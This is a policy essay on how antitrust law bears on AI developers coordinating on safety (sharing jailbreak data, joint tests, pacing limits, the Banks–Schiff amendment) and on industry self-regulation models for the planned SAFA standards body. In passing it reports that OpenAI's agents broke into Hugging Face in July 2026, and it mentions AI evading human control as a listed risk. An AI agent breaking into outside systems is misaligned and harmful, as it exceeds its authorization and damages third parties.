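*Sharing vulnerability data.* A developer that discovers a way around a model's safeguards may want to warn the others. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of technical cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq calls their statement a useful template because it covered threat signatures and defensive measures and left out prices, output and strategic plans. Congress went further in 2015 and exempted the exchange of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. Developers can therefore probably share jailbreaks now, but the antitrust risk grows if engineers explain a flaw by describing an unreleased model and when it will go on sale.

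*Common safety tests.* OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but used only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have avoided sharing unreleased models for fear of antitrust scrutiny. Judges would probably assess a common test under the rule of reason, since it helps customers compare products and does not stop anyone from selling. *Allied Tube* still applies to how the developers write the test. They would lower their legal risk if they gave outsiders votes, published the technical reasons for each requirement, and let each company decide for itself what to do after a bad result.

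*A joint limit on pace* is the hardest of the four to defend, because it can look like a plain restriction on output. Felstead's article on pausing examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, other developers stop work on similar models, and all resume when the danger is under control. The risk depends on how firmly the scheme binds them. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is little risk. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who orders the pauses, they have a better defence than under a direct pact, but one company's failed test still holds back the others' products. A formal agreement to pause might be illegal per se.

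Felstead points out that the commitment, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause effective also prove that there was an agreement. An illegal contract would do developers little good, since no court would enforce it against a member that broke it.

Promises that AI developers have already made can also raise antitrust problems. OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the other company's consent to assist, so Felstead thinks carrying out the clause could amount to an agreement to restrict output. He doubts the clause will ever be used, because its conditions are so vague.

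If all five developers had agreed in February 2026 to reject the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" clause, the nearest precedent would be *Trial Lawyers*, because sellers would have been withholding their services from a government to change the terms of sale. The developers would answer that they were not seeking more money and expected to lose some. This real difference brings them closer to *Claiborne Hardware*, particularly because a limit on domestic surveillance protects other people's constitutional rights.

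I would not expect it to be enough on its own.

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, arguing that insurers would use them to make bad decisions about patients' treatment. The agreement did not fix a price, but the Supreme Court condemned it under the rule of reason because the dentists were jointly withholding something their customers wanted. A political motive does not always protect a joint refusal either. When American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, the Court held in 1982 that they had broken labour law and that the First Amendment did not excuse them.

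The government would also have an unusual role in such a case, because the Pentagon would be the customer and the Justice Department could prosecute. The United States can itself sue for triple damages when an antitrust violation raises its costs as a buyer. A developer can avoid the problem by deciding alone, for its own reasons, and saying so publicly.

| Agreement | Likely test | Closest precedent | Main risk |
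|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerability data | Rule of reason | 2014 agency statement | Talk spreads to release plans |
| Common safety tests | Rule of reason | *Allied Tube* | Members write tests that favour their own products |
| Joint limit on pace | Possibly per se | *Professional Engineers* | A court sees a restriction on output |
| Joint refusal of a Pentagon term | Unsettled | *Trial Lawyers* | The customer can also prosecute |

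### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Anthropic had been moving towards a joint limit for months. In an essay that Felstead discussed in June, its research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead thought Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against such an agreement.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He gave two reasons for acting now: AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July. Holland & Knight summarises his proposal in three steps:

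1. Independent evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, work inside each developer with access like an employee's. They check whether it follows its safety rules and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators station inside large banks.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits. A model that shows a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into software unaided, would have to pass specified safety checks before its developer went further. The limits could also cover computing power, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.
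3. Governments extend the arrangement to non-democratic countries, with inspections to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, which it could do because that step, unlike the second, requires no agreement between competitors. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, and mentioned "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote. He wrote that officials would not have to attend the talks but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

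That wording covers less than the plan requires. A waiver for conversations would let developers discuss a cap on computing power, but they would also need protection for the cap itself, which is the part a court is most likely to condemn.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei, which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) called a rare meeting of minds. However, Altman wrote that while OpenAI welcomed a federal framework, "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He and Amodei could both be right, because embedded evaluators and shared test results need no exemption, while a binding cap on training probably does.

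Two days after the essay appeared, Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". The companies were asking his administration for permission to slow down because of a danger he denied.

### How officials and lawmakers replied

Four current and former antitrust officials doubted that the companies needed an exemption, according to the Mondaq analysis. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination might shield the leading companies from competition. His predecessor, Lina Khan, wrote that existing laws already dealt with dangerous products and that AI was not exempt from them. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work.

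Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, was the most accommodating. He thought existing law left room for cooperation on safety, and said that anyone from a frontier laboratory who brought the department a concern "would get a meeting". The department was reportedly considering new guidance, with the 2014 cybersecurity statement as one model.

Their answers are persuasive for shared vulnerabilities and joint testing, but they barely address the pace of development. The 2014 statement worked because it excluded output and strategic plans, which are what a pacing agreement would cover. Kanter's distinction between security cooperation and cartels also depends on officials being able to tell which one a joint training cap is.

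Guidance would help even with the easier cases. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into what should replace the guidelines, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work. The agencies did not appear to have issued final guidance on AI safety agreements by early December. Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, though judges might find it persuasive.

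Senator Josh Hawley said "No to the antitrust exemption" on 30 September, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He preferred to make companies liable for harm their AI agents cause. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reported that some smaller technology companies also objected to the exemption.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, and they claim that the companies agreed, mostly on 12 September, to slow down and so reduced what subscribers get for their money. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July staff letter,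 in which staff complained of competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The plaintiffs object to private agreement between competitors. Closely following the reasoning of *Professional Engineers*, their complaint argues that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

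The subscribers will have difficulty showing what the companies agreed to. Endorsing an essay does not commit a company to a date, a limit or a particular model, and Amodei wrote that the second step would need government support. The July letter asked the government to act, so Noerr-Pennington protects it as a petition, though a court may still consider it as evidence of what the companies wanted. The subscribers also have to show that they got less for their money, which was hard to do within a week of the essay.

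The plaintiffs' best argument would come from *Interstate Circuit*. Amodei published a plan that depended on his rivals' participation, each of them knew that the others had read it, and three accepted in public on the same day. If all four had then delayed their next models by similar periods, a jury could infer an agreement. The plaintiffs can cite Anthropic's delay to pretraining in November, but Amodei's explanation for it did not depend on any rival's conduct, and one company's delay is weak evidence of an agreement among four. No report of a ruling on the complaint had appeared by early December.

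The suit may matter more for its deterrent effect than for its chance of success. Executives who want to discuss a slowdown now know that plaintiffs may quote their posts, and their lawyers will probably tell them to post less. Fewer posts would make it harder for rivals to build the confidence in one another that a stag hunt requires.

### The Banks–Schiff amendment

Two senators had drafted an exemption before Amodei asked for one. On 13 July, Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted it as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about AI security risks, or that coordinate to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce such risks. Companies that coordinate in this way would first have to notify the Attorney General in writing and describe the risk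 and the restriction.

The amendment lists the risks it covers, including help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, AI that evades human control, dangerous self-improvement, and theft or use of models by hostile states. The exemption works as a defence in court, and a company relying on it would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. A company that delayed its model partly for safety and partly to save money could lose the exemption.

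Mass surveillance by an American agency is not on the list, so the amendment would probably not protect a joint refusal of the Pentagon's clause. Its provision on sharing information expressly does not permit boycotts. The amendment would let developers coordinate to stop a model from escaping their control, but it would not help them coordinate against a government that wanted to misuse one.

The antitrust exemption's prospects were unclear in December. Latta had offered nearly identical wording in the House in June, in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. In September, Ashley Gold (2026) reported in Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, though according to the headline they had only sought one. Congress had still not passed the defence bill in late November, when Kasanmascheff,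 in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, described the AI measures lawmakers were pressing for and did not mention an antitrust exemption.

### Other forms of permission

Without a new law, developers have three main options.

AI developers can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. The department issued such letters quickly in 2020, when medical suppliers wanted to coordinate deliveries during the pandemic. A letter covers only the conduct the companies describe, and the department can change its mind. The letter also does not stop a subscriber from suing.

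The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects a narrower set of activities more reliably. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture, which needs no approval, are entitled to have it judged under the rule of reason and pay only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Developers could use the act for shared testing or joint research on safeguards, but Felstead notes that it expressly excludes agreements to restrict output. He proposes an amendment that would allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger and expire after a fixed time.

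The third option is a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the same law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. The government sponsors the agreement, and the Attorney General has to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would serve the purpose. Companies that follow it have a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency made one with suppliers of medical equipment in 2020. Congress designed these agreements mainly to help industry produce and deliver what the country needs in an emergency, and nobody has tested whether one could be used to limit production. An administration would also have to declare that frontier AI threatened national defence, so one that had called the danger a hoax would have to reverse its position.

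| Route | Could it cover a limit on pace? | Protection from private suits | How the state could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Yes, if the department agrees | None | The department changes its position |
| Cooperative research act | No | Rule of reason and single damages | Congress amends the act |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Possibly | A defence, if companies follow the agreement | Officials end or alter the agreement |
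| Banks–Schiff amendment | Yes, for listed risks | A defence that companies must prove | Congress repeals it |
| Legal duty to stop at a set threshold | Yes | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy | Congress repeals it |

Felstead considers a legal duty the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. It would not require the companies to negotiate with each other.

### Who holds the waiver

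A waiver for a coalition of developers gives the government leverage over it. Suppose that five developers have a business review letter for a six-month limit on training. In the third month, an intelligence agency asks them to help with a surveillance programme that they consider illegal, and they prepare to sue together. An official mentions that the department is reconsidering its letter. If the department withdraws it, the developers must either abandon the limit or continue and risk triple damages. The official can therefore put pressure on them without making an explicit threat over the lawsuit. Anthropic's experience in June, when Lutnick lifted the export controls but reserved the right to restore them, suggests that American officials understand how useful conditional permission can be.

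The danger depends on the form of permission. Developers would be most exposed under a Defense Production Act agreement, because the department sponsoring it could be the one they might need to resist. Under the Banks–Schiff amendment, they would only have to notify the Attorney General, who could not refuse the notice. But the Attorney General serves the president and could still sue, and the developers would then have to prove their good faith. The notices would also be exempt from disclosure, so the public might not learn which limits the companies had proposed or whether officials had used them as leverage.

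Developers can reduce their dependence on the executive branch by keeping agreements to limit training separate from joint advocacy. They need a waiver for a joint limit on training, but not for a joint lawsuit, a shared brief or a common request to Congress, because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects all of those and the executive branch cannot revoke it. If one organisation both negotiated training limits and represented the companies against the Pentagon, the government would have a reason to threaten the training agreement in order to discourage the advocacy.

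## Self-regulation and the planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint organisation in late 2026. According to reports, it would write safety standards for developers of frontier models, including its founders, rather than negotiate training limits or fight the Pentagon. Other industries have regulated themselves in this way for decades, with very uneven results.

### Why a member keeps the rules

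An industry body has to find out whether its members follow the rules, and it has to make breaking them cost more than it saves. Suppose that ignoring a standard saves a company $b$, that the body discovers this with probability $p$, and that it can then impose a loss of $L$ through fines, expulsion or embarrassment in front of competitors. The company can also resign, which costs it $E$. It will resign rather than accept a larger penalty, so it keeps the standard only if

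$$b \leq p \times \min(L, E).$$

Suppose skipping a round of safety tests saves a developer $50 million, and inspectors would catch it one time in four. The penalty must then be at least $200 million to deter this. But a developer can resign instead of paying. If resigning would cost it only $40 million in bad publicity, the standards body cannot enforce any rule that costs its members more than $10 million to follow.

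Better information raises $p$, while peer pressure and formal sanctions raise $L$. A government can raise $E$ by requiring companies to be members in order to do business, or by having harsher rules ready for nonmembers. Three American industries show what happens when some of these measures are missing.

### Chemical makers

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, partly to repair the industry's reputation and head off new laws. Members had to endorse its principles, work towards six codes of practice on matters such as process safety and pollution prevention, and report their own progress. During the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside inspections, and it apparently expelled nobody for poor performance.

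Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants inside and outside the programme. They weighted each plant's reported chemical releases by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business. Heavier polluters were more likely to join. Once the programme was running, its members reduced their relative pollution more slowly than non-members did. King and Lenox took this as evidence that companies will use a shared label and leave the effort to others if nobody can punish them.

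Companies that join a programme may differ from those that don't in unmeasured ways. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* and still found that members' plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. But their companion study estimated that membership reduced accidents by about 69 percent. The same weak programme probably worked for accidents and not for pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI developers behave similarly, they will follow shared rules against the theft of their models more faithfully than rules against harms to outsiders.

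### Nuclear operators

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) dates from 1979, the year of the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Every American company that runs a nuclear power plant belongs to it. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how it gained real authority. Its inspection teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, spend days watching how a plant operates and then grade it. INPO shows the grades to all the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when setting premiums.

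Rees's title refers to the executives' belief that another serious accident anywhere might finish the whole industry, so each had reason to care about the others' plants. But peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect on its managers. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had the information and the moral authority, but it took the government's order to make the company's board listen. INPO then gave the board a scathing report on the company's management, and the top executives left.

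The nuclear industry's safety record improved greatly during the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. Nobody can say how much of this INPO caused, because every operator belonged to it, leaving no comparison group, and the federal regulator was also getting stricter. INPO also had an advantage that the AI industry lacks. Most nuclear operators were then regional monopolies, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor.

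Other industries have found INPO hard to copy. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. The commission advised against putting it under the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry, but the industry put its new safety centre there.

### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organisation that polices US brokerage firms. It has had that name since 2007, but its legal basis dates to a 1938 act. A firm that wants to deal in securities with the public generally has to join, so resigning means closing that business. FINRA examines members' records and can fine or expel them. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty at the time.

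The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules after the public has had a chance to comment. The SEC also hears appeals from FINRA's disciplinary decisions, and a firm that loses its appeal can take the case to a federal court.

In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police Nasdaq dealers, who had great influence over it, and forced it to separate its regulatory work from the business of running the market. Two years earlier, the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz had already reported, using public price data, that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide.

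FINRA's supervision is still far from complete. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* that 7 percent of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of those were repeat offenders. The researchers could count these advisers because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary histories.

### The AI industry's promises so far

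In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. Nine more companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used public evidence to grade all sixteen. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average score was just over half. On protecting weights the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

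These grades measure what companies disclose, so a developer with excellent security that publishes nothing about it would also score zero. The developer might have good reasons for not publishing, but the promise then reassures only people who already trust the company.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent. Most frameworks did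 not specify the capabilities at which development would pause, although this was a central part of the promise. The criteria are demanding, and a company could manage risk well with a poorly written framework, so the low scores are stronger evidence of weak documents than of poor conduct.

When a company appears to break such a promise, outsiders have nowhere to take a complaint. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians could only publish an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

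The industry already has a joint organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum publishes technical guidance and helps fund safety research, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It has no power to inspect or penalise members.

The pledges have continued in the same form. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Canada's Cohere, agreed in the "Paris call" to permit some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* found in November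 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside the companies. Anthropic argued that month that tests using a single prompt may miss how a model behaves later in a conversation. Common standards would therefore have to improve the tests as well as require them.

### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

Demis Hassabis published his plan for a standards body on 14 July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes his proposal as a US-led organisation, modelled on FINRA, that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry if necessary. ETV Bharat noted that it could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation. The Straits Times quoted Hassabis as expecting most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need excellent engineers and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

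Among Hassabis's competitors, Altman called his plan "thoughtful" and Musk called it "a good starting point", according to The Next Web. In August, Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work and became chair of DeepMind, saying he would spend more time on policy, as reported in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing a joint body before Amodei's essay of 12 September, so the essay made an existing plan more visible and possibly more urgent.

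Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this version depended on a draft executive order that failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to 李, the White House responded to objections from Zuckerberg and Huang by telling the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

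The plan gave SAFA four main functions, by 李's account:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out what the companies' earlier voluntary promises require of them
- accrediting independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would also run tests itself. CAISI already runs some, and a few members wanted to add more. Nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

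The candidates under discussion for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser came from both political parties. They included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had already approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 reported that they had not contacted everyone on the list. Two candidates for scientific adviser would bring both expertise and conflicts of interest. Beth Barnes founded METR, which evaluates the same developers and might need SAFA's accreditation. Paul Christiano sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advised CAISI.

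Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to face assessment in the first round, though SAFA could cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would write the benchmarks that decide which models count as frontier, a power that rivals such as Cohere's chief executive already distrust.

SAFA is best treated as a plan, because there was no reliable evidence by early December 2026 that it had launched. An October report on a news aggregator site claimed that the companies had founded a body, but none of them had announced it. CNA's list of the milestones that the White House published on 3 December does not mention such a body.

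The delay matters because the signatories of the White House Accord have to hire external auditors by 31 December, so they will choose and pay their first auditors before SAFA is ready to accredit any. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, described the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asked, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from strict accreditation, but the question is fair.

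### SAFA beside the precedents

The reported plan takes FINRA as its model. In its details it looks more like Responsible Care.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of information | Members' own reports | Inspections by industry peers | Examinations and compulsory records | Outside tests and incident reports |
| Penalties | None in practice | Grades shown to peers, dearer insurance | Fines and expulsion | Not set out |
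| Cost of leaving | Low | High | Loss of the business | Probably low |
| Role of the state | Might pass new laws | Can shut a plant | Approves rules and hears appeals | No oversight planned |

SAFA could still produce better information than Responsible Care did, since outside tests and accredited auditors would reveal much more than companies' own reports. Peer pressure is harder to predict. AI developers partly share the consequences of each other's accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the whole industry faced demands for regulation. But a business customer who loses trust in one developer can switch to another within weeks, which a nuclear utility's customers could not do. A developer may therefore gain from a rival's accident as long as the government's reaction is mild.

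SAFA's small size would also be a problem. FINRA has more than three thousand member firms and can expel one with little loss of income. If three founders pay most of SAFA's bills in equal shares, it would lose about a third of its income by expelling one, and a founder could put nearly as much pressure on it by threatening to resign. The founders could reduce this danger by paying several years' fees in advance, with no refund for a member who leaves.

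SAFA's standards may gain some legal force even without a federal overseer. California's frontier AI act requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks use industry-consensus best practices. A developer that wrote SAFA's standards into its framework and then ignored them could face a small penalty under the act. Enterprise customers might also refuse to buy uncertified models, which would cost a developer much more.

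### Insurers and licensed private regulators

Some writers want insurers to push AI developers to be careful, as they helped to do with nuclear plant operators. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge careless ones more. In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining a safety standard, audits and insurance for AI agents.

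Frontier models are much harder to insure than a customer-service agent. Insurers set prices from past losses, and no such record exists for the disasters that worry developers most. A policy also covers only what the developer would have to pay, up to a limit. A catastrophe with damages of a hundred times the limit costs the insurer no more than an accident that just reaches it, so the insurer has little reason to pay to prevent the catastrophe.

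*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a market of private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and license private organisations to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy supervision from a licensed regulator, and the government could withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed. This would give SAFA the strong deterrent to leaving that it lacks. But developers would choose and pay their own regulators, and the agencies that overrated mortgage securities before 2008 were also paid by the companies whose products they rated. The scheme depends on the government measuring outcomes well enough to catch lenient regulators.

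Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over harm their models cause if they accept supervision by a licensed private body. Developers that left would lose this protection, which might be worth billions. The public would give up its right to sue in exchange for the supervision, which would be a bad trade if the standards turned out to be weak.

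In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek reprint of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) argues that the realistic near-term option is an international standards body modelled on those of global finance, since the United States and China are unlikely to agree on a binding treaty. These financial bodies usually rely on national governments to put their standards into law. A body that answered to several governments would be harder for any one of them to control.

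### Restraining the state or standing in for it

SAFA's reported functions don't cover what governments do with AI. Its standards would apply to developers, so a company could meet all of them and still sell its model for mass domestic surveillance. Of the four conditions for a check on government, SAFA would formally meet independence, but it has no obvious power to use against overreach.

SAFA could still help a developer that faces an arbitrary order. When Anthropic disputed the export order of June 2026, its main evidence came from its own tests. The same results would have been much more persuasive to Congress or a judge if they had come from a body that Google and OpenAI also paid for. But the other members might prefer the body to stay silent while a competitor's best model was off the market. SAFA would have to commit in advance to publishing such results, and that commitment would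 have to bind its board even when members objected.

The precedents suggest that state backing makes a private body effective against its members but also unlikely to resist the state. FINRA has power over brokers because the SEC backs it, which also leaves it in no position to defy the SEC. INPO's power over nuclear operators depended on their fear of the federal regulator. SAFA would have no overseer and so would avoid this dependence, but it would probably have less power over its members.

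Even without oversight of SAFA, officials can still reach every founder through contracts, export controls and private phone calls, and could press them to write a government's wishes into SAFA's standards. Something similar happened in Hollywood, where from 1934 the studios' trade association required every film to have a certificate from its own censors, largely to fend off a religious boycott and federal censorship. A member that released a film without one risked a $25,000 fine, and uncertified films had almost nowhere to play because the big studios owned most of the leading cinemas. The studios avoided federal censorship by making many of the cuts that federal censors would have made, and a film-maker who objected to a cut could not challenge it in court as an act of government.

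SAFA could stand in for the state in the same way. Officials could point to it when Congress asks why no binding rules exist. If SAFA refused to certify a model, its developer might lose customers without the hearing or appeal that a public agency would normally have to provide. American courts have begun to insist on public review where private regulators have official power. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from using a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. That protection exists because Congress gave FINRA its role, so it would not apply to a purely voluntary SAFA.

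SAFA would be more useful against overreach if its members reported every government demand to loosen a model's safeguards, restrict its release or cut off a group of users. SAFA could publish the totals and, where the law allows, the demands themselves. The companies that campaigned against surveillance in 2013 wanted the right to publish similar figures. No member would have to refuse a sale, so the antitrust risk would be small, and a developer under pressure could see whether its rivals had received the same demand. SAFA would have to leave out classified demands, though, and the military and intelligence agencies could classify most of theirs.

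## Public interest or protection of incumbents

SAFA's three founders would write standards for a market they already lead, and critics see the same pattern across the campaign for AI safety rules. Andrew Ferguson's remark about "moat-digging" is one example. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reported that some lawmakers suspect Anthropic of using safety to shut out competitors. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors".

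### Capture, rivals' costs and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains the regulation it wants and gains the most from it. Industries want subsidies, barriers to new competitors and limits on substitute products, and politicians want votes and money. The cost to each member of the public is too small to be worth fighting, which is also how Olson explained why consumers seldom organise. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States with more farm trucks tended to allow heavier loads, even after Stigler controlled for road quality.

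Later writers have broadened the idea of capture. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, defines it as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". By that definition, nurses who persuade a health ministry to require better masks have captured the ministry. The narrower sense, officials serving the industry they oversee, is more useful. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, also counts officials who serve some other special interest instead of the public.

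Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) describes how a leading company can profit from a change that raises everyone's costs, provided that its competitors' costs rise more. If the market price then rises by more than the leader's own average cost, the leader earns more on every sale. Unlike a price war, the strategy doesn't require the leader to lose money first. In the coal dispute behind *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a small mining company made an accusation of this kind, claiming that the union and the large operators had agreed on wages that big mechanised mines could afford and small ones could not.

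The economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how such rules win enough support to pass. Baptists wanted laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same laws because they could then sell illegal liquor without competition for a day. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' moral argument in public while quietly taking money from the bootleggers.

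Each of these ideas can be true without the others. Capture concerns the loyalty of officials, but a company can raise its rivals' costs with no official involved, as the steel-pipe makers did when they packed a private association's vote against plastic pipe. A bootlegger's support for a law also doesn't make the law bad. If safety rules prevented a disaster, the public would be better off even if Anthropic's shareholders also gained. Proving capture requires showing that the rule serves the industry at the public's expense, not only that a company likes it.

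### The entrenchment argument

AI Central, an opinion newsletter, applied the argument to the White House Accord. It pointed to a line in the 308-word document saying that the measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" over time. If Congress did so, the six signatories would have written the rules in advance and already be complying with them, while open-weight developers, mid-sized competitors and independent researchers would have to build the same machinery from nothing. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

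1. Joint rules create fixed costs, which a company pays whatever its size.
2. Fixed costs weigh most heavily on small companies.
3. The leading companies write the rules.
4. The rules go beyond what the risk requires.

The conclusion that the rules protect the leaders at the public's expense depends on all four premises. If the rules are no stricter than the danger warrants, for example, they still burden small companies, but that burden is necessary for safety.

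### Which costs are fixed

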